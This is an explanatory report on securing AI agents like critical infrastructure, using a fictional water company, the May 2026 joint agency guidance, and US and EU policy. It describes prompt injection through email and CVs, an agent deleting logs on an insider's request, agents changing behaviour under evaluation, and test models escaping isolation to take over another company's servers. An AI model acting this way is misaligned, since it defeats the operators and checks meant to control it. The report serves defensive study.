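# Treating AI systems as critical infrastructure: trust boundaries, human approval and the cost in speed

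## What critical-infrastructure security is and how it applies to AI

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's safety, health, economy or security, such as power grids, water works, hospitals and payment networks. US law defines it similarly, as systems and assets so vital that their loss would be debilitating in any of these areas. *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023), from the research organisation MITRE, adds that the label always depends on whom a system is critical for and in what way. The US government recognises 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, from dams and chemicals to financial services, and private companies own and run many of the systems in them.

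The people who protect critical infrastructure assume that parts will fail and that someone will attack. They design systems to limit the damage and to let people stop the machinery and take over. Several governments' security agencies and a growing number of engineers now want the same approach for AI systems that act on their own.

### Basic terms

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as pumps, valves and breakers. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how OT differs from office computing. An office server can usually restart without much harm, but a controller in the middle of a treatment process often can't, and operators plan outages days or weeks ahead. Plant equipment lasts ten to fifteen years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office equipment.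 Office security puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first, while in a plant human safety comes before everything else, and NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through software tools, often without a person at each step. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that turns a model into an agent. The agent takes in information about its surroundings, such as a sensor reading, an email or the result of its last action, and works out what to do next. It then acts through a tool such as a database or an ordering system, updates its memory, and repeats the loop until a stopping condition ends the run. Errors can build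 up from one pass to the next. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), hostile text that makes a chatbot write something misleading can make an agent run code or leak private data.

A trust boundary is a point in a system where data, commands or authority pass between parts trusted to different degrees, so whatever crosses it must be checked. Examples include the link between a utility's office network and its pumps, and the point where a stranger's email enters a program that can spend money.

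A human control point is any place in a workflow where a person can approve, watch, interrupt, or review and undo what the system does. It is an approval point if the action waits until a person agrees. A live display and a stop button give an operator two control points, but neither is an approval point because the system acts without waiting for the operator to agree.

### The working principles

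Several of the cases below come from one attack. On July 26 and 27, 2026, attackers hit the operational technology (OT) of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). Officials have not said publicly how the attackers got in or who they were.

Infrastructure security starts from the worst consequence and works back to the equipment. MITRE advises deciding which outcomes are unacceptable before deciding whether to use AI in an infrastructure function at all. A 2013 presidential order applied this thinking to cyber security. Officials narrowed an enormous field to a short list of organisations whose disruption through a cyber incident could be catastrophic. The exercise later helped guide priorities in the high-voltage power grid, one of the few areas that went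 on to adopt formal security requirements.

Critical-infrastructure security also involves separating networks. In a conference talk reported in Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, the security entrepreneur Erik Vaughan cited the US nuclear regulator's requirement that plants cut reactor safety systems off from outside communication. Plants can do this with an air gap, meaning no connection at all, or with a data diode, hardware that physically lets data flow in only one direction. By Vaughan's account, the Minnesota controllers were connected through mobile modems with default passwords and no internal divisions in the network. In Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026), the security firm Tenable describes similar exposure at small utilities more widely and attributes it to tight budgets and a lack of specialist staff.

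Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. For example, many industrial controllers have a physical key switch, and NIST advises leaving it in the "Run" position unless an engineer is actively programming the device. Engineers should also have separate accounts for the office and plant networks, so that a password stolen from one doesn't give access to the other.

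Hazardous plants add a safety layer that is independent of the controller. The best-known kind is the safety instrumented system, which is common in chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants. It has its own sensors, logic and final control elements, such as shut-off valves, and often keeps working when the main control system fails because it doesn't depend on it. A warning that US agencies expanded four days before the Minnesota attacks shows why this separation matters. In a campaign against industrial controllers, Iranian-affiliated attackers had altered the data on operators' screens and disabled shutdown and alarm logic. An operator looking at a false display has no reason to step in, and an alarm inside the compromised system may never sound. Some newer products combine control and safety functions so that the two can exchange information, but this reduces the separation between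 them.

The safety layer is designed to bring the process to a safe state, the condition in which a failed system does the least harm. In a refinery, an emergency shutdown system might close the feed to a unit once pressure passes a preset limit. But shutting equipment off isn't always safe. Stopping a chlorine pump prevents an overdose but leaves the water untreated, so a water works also needs a way to hold that water back or to use its stored supply for a while.

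Operators also keep manual operation possible. NIST describes a planned step down from full automation to an emergency mode, in which operators do more, and then to a manual mode with no automation. In July, public works staff in South St. Paul switched to manual operation and service never stopped, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. In Braham, a smaller city, workers noticed that a well was malfunctioning before any automated alert reached them. They isolated the affected system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in about 90 minutes. The recovery also depended on the city's water tower, which normally holds about two days of drinking water.

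All of this decays without practice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wants operators to rehearse the switch to manual in exercises and drills as well as document it, according to the law firm Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. Crowell notes that a written recovery procedure may depend on a licensing server or a link to the business network, which may be unavailable during the crisis. International advice from July 2026, which WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026) summarises for water utilities, goes further. It asks operators to be able to cut vital OT off from every other network and keep running that way for an extended period.

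### Three meanings of "AI as critical infrastructure"

People use the phrase in three senses, and arguments about it often mix them up.

Some people who talk about treating AI as critical infrastructure mean AI used inside a grid or plant. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, covers this case. AI near the equipment is typically a predictive model that detects a failing bearing or an odd reading. Large language models (LLMs) usually run in the business network, where they may work on data exported from the plant. CISA and its partners write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT) environments, and they want every process that AI assists to be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual control.

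Others who call AI critical infrastructure mean the AI industry itself. *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, a commentary in SC Media, argues that the US government should protect the industry as a critical sector.

The main subject here is the wider practice of running any powerful agent, in any business, with the discipline of an industrial plant. Tsipursky's *AI Infrastructure Needs Authority Budgets Before Agents Get the Keys* gives a small example from telecoms. A network-management agent might read telemetry, the stream of measurements that equipment reports, and recommend changes. It could not reroute traffic, reset credentials, change billing records or spend money without explicit approval. A bank or a hospital could adopt the same rule. This practice overlaps with securing AI in plants, since an agent at a utility may need both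 sets of rules.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

The main official text on running agents this way is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* ("agentic" means built from agents), which CISA (2026) announced on May 1. Six agencies from five countries wrote it: the Australian directorate's cyber security centre, CISA and the National Security Agency from the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, with separate advice for agent developers, vendors and operators.

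The agencies' starting advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should also consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or needs to be done at all. Until standards mature, the agencies would put resilience ahead of efficiency.

They sort the risks of agents into five groups and illustrate each with a scenario.

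| Risk group | What goes wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent holds more access than its task needs | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool it uses, inherits that access and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | Weak set-up leaves openings | A customer-support agent relies on permissions from start-up. An attacker gets in through an outside scheduling component and moves on to billing and refunds |
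| Behaviour | The agent acts in ways nobody intended, or obeys someone it shouldn't | An insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". It deletes the logs |
| Structural | Faults spread through connected agents and tools | Planning agents hand vague tasks back and forth until resources run short. Others then accept invented results as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can reconstruct who or what caused an outcome | Several agents share the work of approving payments, one goes out wrongly, and the scattered logs don't show why |

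The purchasing scenario is an example of what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which someone with low privileges tricks a program with high privileges into acting for them. The problem is much older than language models. In the first three scenarios, the trouble begins when an organisation grants broad access, before any model behaves strangely.

That fits the agencies' general position that AI security belongs within ordinary cyber security, not in a separate discipline. AI systems run on software and hardware and communicate over networks, so they face many of the same threats as other IT, and organisations can apply methods they already have, including identity management, layered defences, monitoring and incident response. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also acknowledge that governance designed for human staff does not always work for agents,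 and that the security tools and standards for agents are immature.

### Does the analogy hold?

A simple pump controller starts the pump when a tank falls below one mark and stops it above another. An engineer can list the ways it can fail: the level sensor sticks, a relay jams, the power drops, or someone changes the marks. Each failure gets its own remedy, such as a second sensor or a spare pump. Safety instrumented systems are based on lists like this. NIST describes them as reducing the likelihood or the consequences of a "previously identified event".

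Nobody can write that list of failures for a language model. CISA and its partners explain that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input does not always produce the same output. Switching the randomness off would make a model more repeatable, but its failures would still be impossible to list, because the input can be any text. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that agents also create and execute new sequences of actions, whereas traditional automation follows sequences set by an engineer. Qi and colleagues describe their own survey of agent risks as illustrative and not a "provably exhaustive enumeration". The Australian directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, which would make a clean test record weaker evidence of how they will behave in service than it is for a relay.

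SC Media's *The AI security control problem* argues that established security methods fit AI badly. Network security inspects traffic, but a prompt injection (text placed in an email, web page or file that a model wrongly obeys as an instruction) can arrive through a valid session and look like any other message. Access management assigns fixed roles, but an agent decides at run time what to do with its access. An access key controls whether a program gets in, but not what it does next. On this view, AI needs its own security disciplines, and organisations that treat it as ordinary software leave no one responsible for the real control points.

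Others agree that AI systems are unpredictable but conclude that this makes the discipline more important. In *Be a good AI ancestor* (Help Net Security, 2026), a former Intel executive grants that autonomy adds complexity but argues that least privilege, supply-chain security and incident response remain essential. Vaughan says in the Computertrends report that engineers know how to limit what models can reach, whereas making models trustworthy is a research problem with no deadline for a solution.

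Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate the principles that require foreseeing a failure from those that limit its damage. Preset shutdown limits and testing against known faults are of the first kind, and they carry over poorly to a language model. Network separation, least privilege and manual fallback limit the damage whatever its cause. Engineers adopted them partly to protect against human intruders, whose next moves nobody could list either. These measures therefore never depended on predictable behavior, and AI agents need them more than the first kind.

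SC Media's objection still applies to what an agent does within its limits. An agent with permission to order chemicals can order the wrong one using valid credentials, and no firewall will detect it. Limits can also fail. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got out of an environment meant to have no internet access and took over servers at another company, Hugging Face. Vaughan believes the environment was isolated by a software setting on a shared cloud machine, not by physical disconnection. If so, the incident is evidence against relying on software rules alone more than against isolation in general. Even so, a boundary around a capable agent needs to be tested as rigorously as the agent itself.

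Security practice for agents is still incomplete. Al-Refai and colleagues found the same gaps in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks, including inadequate human oversight and little use of formal verification together with live monitoring. They propose graded assurance of the kind that aviation and car safety already use.

### An invented example: the water company

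The example throughout is a fictional water company, and all figures about it are invented. The company supplies 200,000 people from two treatment works and runs one AI agent, built on a language model, in its business network.

The agent has four jobs. It reads plant telemetry (flow, tank levels, and the chlorine left in the water leaving each works). It reads and answers about 300 customer emails a day. It orders treatment chemicals. It also proposes changes to chlorine dosing, such as a rise from 0.8 to 1.0 milligrams per litre in a hot week, when chlorine breaks down faster. An ordinary controller, whose possible failures an engineer can list, runs the dosing pumps.

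The company has a decent reason for giving all four jobs to one agent. A dozen complaints about the taste of chlorine from a single district are evidence about dosing, and a system with access to both the complaints and the telemetry can connect them sooner than two departments would. But anyone with an email address can write to that inbox. The worst consequence is water reaching homes with too little chlorine to kill germs, or with so much that it does harm.

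When AI uses plant data, CISA and its partners prefer designs that push the data out of the OT network and give the AI system no persistent access to the network. The company can send its telemetry out this way, but a dosing proposal travels inward, towards the pumps, and comes from a program that reads mail from strangers.

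## Deciding which AI systems are critical, and who can require controls

The water company's agent does four jobs, and guarding a reply about a late bill as tightly as a change in chlorine dose would waste money and attention. Infrastructure engineers start from the worst consequence. Here, that means ranking each job by how badly it could harm the service if the system failed or an attacker controlled it. How advanced the AI is matters much less, so a simple model that influences a chlorine dose can be more critical than an advanced one that drafts press releases.

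### Working back from the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research centre, developed a method of this kind, called Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering, for operators of power grids and other infrastructure. It has four phases. Managers and engineers first name the organisation's essential functions and the events that would stop it performing them. They score each event on criteria such as how many people it would hurt, how long it would last, what recovery would cost and whether staff could still trust their equipment afterwards. They take only the few worst events forward.

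In the second phase, the team traces everything those events depend on, including devices, software, contractors and documents. In the third, it plans the attack as a skilled intruder would and looks for steps the intruder could not avoid. In the last phase, engineers change the design so the attack can no longer produce the consequence. They prefer physical changes that no software command can override, such as fitting a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount.

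The team gives likelihood little weight in the ranking because it assumes that a capable attacker will get in. Many risk assessors would object. In HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, the former CIA official Jennifer Ewbank describes a December 2024 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors faulted the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) because its guidance on AI risk to infrastructure did not fully cover both the probability of an attack and the harm it could do. Probability estimates are useful when they are based on a record of past failures, as they are for pumps and relays. No such record exists for a new agent whose failures can't be listed in advance, so any estimate would be mostly guesswork. Ranking by consequence avoids that guesswork but risks spending money to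 guard against events that never happen.

The same reasoning works for AI systems in four steps: naming the function that must not fail, tracing which AI systems can stop or corrupt it, asking how fast the harm would spread and whether a substitute exists, and assigning a tier. The tiers add to the laboratory's method, which ends in a short list of events and a set of engineering changes. Tiers are useful to a company that runs many AI systems and can't study them all in the same depth.

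The water company's critical function is supplying 200,000 people with safe drinking water. The events to prevent are the two worst consequences named earlier, too little chlorine and far too much. Customer service and purchasing matter to the business, but the company could lose either for a few days without anyone falling ill.

Next, the company has to trace the agent's influence as well as its commands. The agent can't start a pump, but an operator acts on its proposals, so a bad proposal can still change the dose. The company also has to consider corruption separately from stoppage. If the agent stops, operators notice and set the dose themselves from their own instruments, but if it keeps running on false data, they may not notice for hours, and they won't take over until they do.

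The company then sorts the four tasks into three tiers. A tier 1 system could harm many people before staff could stop it. A tier 2 system could do so only if another safeguard also failed, or only after days. Harm from a tier 3 system stays small, and the company can repair it. All figures in the table are invented.

| Task | Worst outcome | Time until harm | Fallback | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
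| Proposing chlorine doses | Unsafe water reaches 120,000 people from one works | 4 hours | Operators set the dose themselves, if they spot the error | 1 |
| Reading telemetry | A false summary hides a falling chlorine level | 4 hours | Operators' own screens and alarms | 2 |
| Ordering chemicals | A works runs out, or receives the wrong chemical | 20 days for a missed order, hours for a wrong delivery | A second supplier, and checks at the gate | 2 |
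| Answering email | A household gets dangerous advice | Hours | A telephone line | 3 |

These ratings depend on how people use the system. If the company retired the operators' own alarms and relied on the agent's summaries instead, telemetry would move to tier 1 even though the software had not changed.

The email rating is the most misleading, because the agent that reads strangers' messages also proposes chlorine doses. An email could therefore lead to the worst event on the list, even though a customer-service manager who looked only at replies to customers would rightly rate the job low. The company has to either treat the whole agent as tier 1 or separate its four jobs, so that nothing in the inbox can reach a dosing proposal unchecked.

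### Depending on the same few providers

The company's agent also relies on systems that other firms own. It might use a model from one firm that runs in a second firm's data centre and reads mail held by a third. Thousands of other organisations use the same three firms.

On November 12, 2026, Microsoft's email service for organisations, Exchange Online, failed around the world, with no attacker involved. Microsoft recorded active impact from 16:20 UTC that day until 16:10 UTC the next, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. In July, Microsoft had introduced a software defect in a gateway that directs traffic, but the defect caused no visible trouble for more than three months. Then a routine resilience measure moved traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, onto the same gateway while nearly 14% of its server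 capacity was offline. As servers failed, Microsoft's systems redirected requests to the remaining ones and overloaded those as well. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding. A separate fault prevented the gateway's partitions from containing the damage.

Barik writes in *Microsoft global outage* that British police forces had trouble receiving online crime reports and that email problems in the National Health Service threatened to delay prescriptions. The outage also disrupted government email in Singapore and Japan. Two Indian airlines had email trouble, but their flights continued.

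OpenAI and Anthropic both reported errors in the connectors that link their models to Microsoft's mail and calendars. If the water company's agent had used one of these connectors, the model would have kept working without access to the inbox. That could be worse than a complete stop, because the agent uses complaints about taste as evidence on dosing. Unless someone has designed it to tell the difference, it can't distinguish a failed connector from a day without complaints.

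Buying from several providers helps less than one might expect. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages that began within about half an hour of each other, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*. All three were working again in under five hours. The coding tool Cursor, which uses models from several companies, also had problems and attributed them to the failures at Grok and Claude. OpenAI described its fault as a routing error and SpaceX attributed Grok's to an outage at a computing centre in Memphis, so the timing may have been a coincidence. A utility that relied on one of these services as a backup for another would still have been without both.

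Outages do not seem to have become much more common. Rob Karas of CISA said on November 18 that his team had compared the previous week's network outages with those of the 52 weeks before and found them up only "a little bit" (MeriTalk, *CISA Official*, 2026). The damage could still be growing, because dependence on a few providers changes how many organisations each outage reaches.

Corruption at a shared provider could be harder to deal with than an outage. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report from the US nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes the term "algorithmic monoculture" from NIST to describe what happens when many important decisions rely on the same model and can all go wrong together. The report also describes how an attacker got malicious instructions into the official version of an Amazon coding assistant in July 2025. The assistant had 964,000 installations,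 and the instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error.

Each customer can correctly rate its own use of a widely used AI product as tier 3, even though the product, across all its customers, belongs in tier 1. The best argument for government involvement is that no single customer is responsible for the combined risk, and few could make a large provider act on it.

### The US argument over designating AI

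Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to add AI to the 16 official critical-infrastructure sectors. The new sector would cover the organisations, facilities, technologies and industries whose main purpose is developing, training, deploying and operating AI systems. This includes models and their software, data centres, the design and manufacture of specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. General infrastructure would count only if it was built for AI or had become an inherent part of AI computing, as with the fibre that links AI data centres. A water company that uses AI would therefore stay in the water sector, while its model provider would join the new one.

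CISA has proposed four tests for a new critical infrastructure sector. The sector must be a collection of assets or systems that serve common functions, and its disruption must be debilitating for the country. Existing rules must fail to manage its risks adequately, and it must stand to gain from the coordination that designation brings. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI passes all four. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) supports its case on the third test, pointing out that no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to attacks on data centres. One such attack came in March 2026, when Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

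Space systems and the bioeconomy were candidates before AI, but the White House left both off its list of critical infrastructure sectors in 2024. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not make sense, and that the risks of the bioeconomy were not unique enough. The nonprofit replies that AI has unique dangers, such as the poisoning of training data and the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about the bioeconomy, but it works less well for the one about space, because the nonprofit itself argues that AI is now part of every other sector.

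Designation would give AI companies access to federal services, often free, including incident response, security software and intelligence on current threats, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. The companies would also have to report serious cyber incidents. A lead agency would identify the firms whose failure would do the most damage and develop security standards with the industry. But the nonprofit separately asks Congress to direct work on enforceable standards, which suggests that a presidential designation would do more to organise help than to impose requirements.

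Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, told CyberScoop that CISA makes the most sense as lead agency. It already manages eight sectors, its legal mission covers infrastructure, and it is used to handling problems that span industries.

The first objection is that AI overlaps with existing sectors. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told CyberScoop that he expects the most advanced models to gain critical status eventually, but that this could happen through the existing information technology and telecommunications sectors. According to HSToday's *From Code to Concrete*, running AI models already draws on at least five sectors, including energy, manufacturing and water. In July 2026, DHS launched ANCHOR-CI, a programme that by Hayden's account lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Regulators could then include the few most important model providers without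 first agreeing on a definition of the AI industry. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, thinks it is unclear whether the programme will improve on the arrangements it replaced.

Hayden also predicts that agencies would compete to lead an AI sector, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken larger roles in AI policy and every agency must agree on who leads. He saw the same problem in the effort to designate space as a critical infrastructure sector. Kolasky adds that the 16 existing sectors differ widely in how well they function, so telling a new one to work like the others would give it little guidance.

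CISA's capacity is also in doubt. The agency lost about a third of its workforce in the first year of the second Trump administration, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk*, although by September 2026 at least 250 people had tentative job offers. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer. CISA was also not among the first agencies to get access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. Without early access to the strongest models, CISA would struggle to lead the sector that makes them.

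Some supporters of designation worry about the compliance burden. Travis Rosiek, an executive at the data-recovery company Rubrik, argues in SC Media for designating AI now but warns against a "regulatory hammer" that slows deployment. He also worries about a "compliance ceiling", where companies meet the written requirements and do no more. He would set targets for outcomes, such as how quickly a company can restore trusted systems. Rubrik sells products for that purpose, but his proposal is consistent with CISA's advice that operators rehearse recovery as well as document it.

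The evidence on shared dependence is a good reason to monitor and protect the largest providers. The case for a separate AI sector is weaker, because adding those companies to existing sectors could achieve much of the same result sooner. Doing so would still leave open who is responsible for AI as a whole.

### Where the administration stood in autumn 2026

The Trump administration first undid its predecessor's measures on advanced AI, then grew more cautious. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, dates the change to an executive order on AI security on June 2, 2026, and a national security memorandum four days later. According to Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026), the order directed CISA to help state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get cyber security tools. The tools could include advanced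 AI models where appropriate, and the order named local utilities among the intended users, so a water company might get federal help to use AI in its defence.

Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, had questioned the idea of an AI sector before the August report. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* quotes him as saying that the things that make AI work, meaning data centres and communications networks, "are probably critical". He described AI itself as something that critical infrastructure produces. He also wants CISA to focus less on classifying whole industries and more on the particular systems whose loss would do the most harm, which is close to the Idaho laboratory's approach. In March he had also played down the importance of formal lead agencies, according to CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up*.

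Andersen's distinction makes sense for outages, since a model stops when its data centre does. It works less well for corruption, because a model can give thousands of customers the same wrong answer while its data centre has power, cooling and a sound network.

The White House set up a task force on AI's cyber security risks, but CISA had no part in its public discussions. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. In late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated programme that includes modernising federal systems. The administration did more about AI and infrastructure security over the autumn, but CISA, which critics wanted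 to put in charge of an AI sector, had a marginal role, and its director doubted that the sector should exist.

### What is law, what is proposed and what is advice

A company deciding how to control its agent will find many documents on the subject and few that bind it.

| Measure | Status | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, critical-infrastructure category | Law, with duties from December 2, 2027 | Suppliers and users of AI safety components |
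| US incident-reporting act (CIRCIA) | Law, with duties once CISA's final rule takes effect | Many organisations in the 16 sectors |
| A US critical-infrastructure sector for AI | Proposal | AI developers, data centres, chip makers |
| Minimum US controls for agents in infrastructure | Proposal | Infrastructure operators |
| Joint agency guidance on agents, May 2026 | Advice | Developers, vendors and operators |
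| DHS framework, 2024 | Advice | Five groups, from cloud providers to the public sector |
| NIST critical-infrastructure profile | Advice, in preparation | Operators and their suppliers |

The EU AI Act comes closest to basing required controls on the harm a failure could cause. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's introductory text gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example and excludes components used only for cybersecurity. The Act also exempts from the high-risk class systems that do narrow or preparatory work and don't materially influence a decision.

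If the water company were in the EU, its chlorine adviser would probably count as high-risk, because a wrong dose endangers health and the adviser's proposals are meant to influence the operator. A separate system for answering email would not count. The legal classification would therefore be close to the company's own tiers, and it gives the company another reason to split the agent.

The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, document how it works, keep logs, and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cyber security. The supplier must also design the system so that people can oversee it. Organisations that use the system must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months. A utility that builds its own dosing adviser on a general-purpose model can legally become the supplier and take on the heavier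 duties. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to December 2, 2027. Until then, European utilities can use the category to see what to prepare for, but it does not oblige them to act.

In the United States, the nearest general law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA. It requires covered organisations to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover more than 300,000 organisations. A 2026 analysis on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, predicted that the final version would come in the autumn. The proposal would cover many companies on size alone and others because of what they do. The second group includes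 water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, so the fictional company would have to report.

It is less clear whether a utility's suppliers must report incidents. The proposed rule mentions data centres only in its definition of another kind of business, though they might fall within the information technology or critical manufacturing sectors. A utility could therefore have to report an incident that began at a data centre, even if the data centre did not have to report it.

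CIRCIA also applies only after something has gone wrong, and it does not require anyone to limit an agent's access. It covers intrusions and other unauthorised acts. If the agent proposed a harmful dose within its own permissions, with no attacker involved, the company would probably have nothing to report.

All other federal measures that address AI across every sector are voluntary. In November 2024, DHS published a framework that divided responsibility for AI in infrastructure among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. It grouped the dangers into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design or implementation. Although the framework dates from the previous administration, Rosiek still recommends it as a basis for shared expectations.

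Ewbank wants to make some controls compulsory for agents in critical infrastructure. Her minimum list in HSToday includes protection against prompt injection, a documented way for people to override important decisions, logs of every autonomous action, and isolation that limits the damage from a compromised agent. She would also give the lead agency for each sector the power and money to set its own standards, since a hospital and a power grid need different ones. She thinks DHS and CISA could make these changes without waiting for comprehensive legislation. The joint guidance of May 2026 already recommends much of this list, so the main disagreement is whether to make it compulsory.

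NIST is preparing more detailed advice in a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which will adapt its general AI risk framework to operators' needs. Sheh and Stanley (2026) set out the plan on April 7 in *Concept Note*. The note's examples include agents that respond to cyber attacks on their own and plant-monitoring systems that detect when conditions have moved outside the range in which engineers verified the systems. It also lists requirements that office software rarely has to meet, such as predictable behaviour and a safe way to fail.

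The concept note is an outline and an invitation to comment, so a utility can't yet test an agent against it. The finished profile should help operators state their requirements in terms that developers and suppliers can act on. A water company with 200,000 customers has little bargaining power over a large model provider, so it would do better to attach a federal text to the contract than to write its own demands.

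## Drawing the trust boundaries around an AI agent

To split its agent safely, the water company needs to know every route by which the inbox could influence a dosing proposal. Engineers find those routes by mapping the agent and everything that exchanges data, commands or authority with it.

### Making the map

Drawing the trust boundaries starts with listing the agent's parts. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent as a model plus its tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflow. A complete list also includes the developer's written instructions, any other agents, and the people inside or outside the organisation who can send the agent text.

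The next step is to draw the flows between the parts. Each tool needs two arrows, one for the agent's request and one for the tool's reply, because each can do a different kind of damage. NIST advises operators to record the protocols as well as the information flows when they map how office and plant processes connect. Many industrial protocols don't verify who sent a command, so a controller may execute any command it receives.

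Every data source then gets a label showing who can write to it. People often label sources by owner instead, which hides the danger that outsiders can write to them. The water company owns its inbox and its customer database, but anyone can send email to the inbox, and customers write to the database whenever they fill in the "notes for the engineer" box on the website. A source with several writers should carry the label of the least trusted writer.

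The last step is to mark a boundary on each flow where trust or privilege changes. For example, trust changes when a stranger's email enters the model, and privilege changes when the model, which can only produce text, calls a tool that can spend money.

Tools made by other companies are harder to label. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that offers only a few optional descriptions of what a tool does. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes making three labels compulsory: what the tool can do (such as read, write or execute), whether its data is confidential, and whether anyone has verified its output. A company can probably rely on the labels for tools it built itself. For other tools, it would have to use only trusted vendors or require someone to certify the labels.

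### Why a model can't keep instructions and data apart

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it should treat only as data. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it for interview.

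The article compares this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. An attacker types a database command into a web form that expects a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command. Nobody can do the same inside a language model, because the developer's instructions and the stranger's email enter it as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), and the model predicts what comes next.

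Developers can mark which text is data, train models to prioritize instructions, or scan for suspicious messages. These measures make prompt injection less likely to work, but none creates a barrier inside the model. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. David C thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection.

A low attack success rate gives less protection than it seems. Suppose the water company's defences stop 999 of every 1,000 malicious emails (an invented figure) and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. An attacker who sends 1,000 emails then has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers may do better, since they can tailor their messages to a particular defence, as Doshi and colleagues point out. But a thousand strange emails are easy to notice, and failed tool calls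 in the logs can expose an attacker who is still experimenting.

David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit what a confused model can do. One rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A member of the public can't order chemicals from the water company's suppliers, so a model that is reading email from the public shouldn't be able to either.

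The rule is easy to apply to a map, but it removes some of the reason for having a general agent. The water company's agent would lose its dosing role as soon as it opened an email, so the company would need a safer way to pass on information from complaints about taste.

### What can go wrong at each crossing

Outside instructions can enter a model's context (the text it works from at a given moment) through web searches, shared documents and customer records as well as email. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend setting a clear order of priority among the instructions in a prompt and having agents consider how trusted each source is. Both measures still depend on the model's judgement, so the map should treat everything the model produces after reading untrusted text as open to influence from that text.

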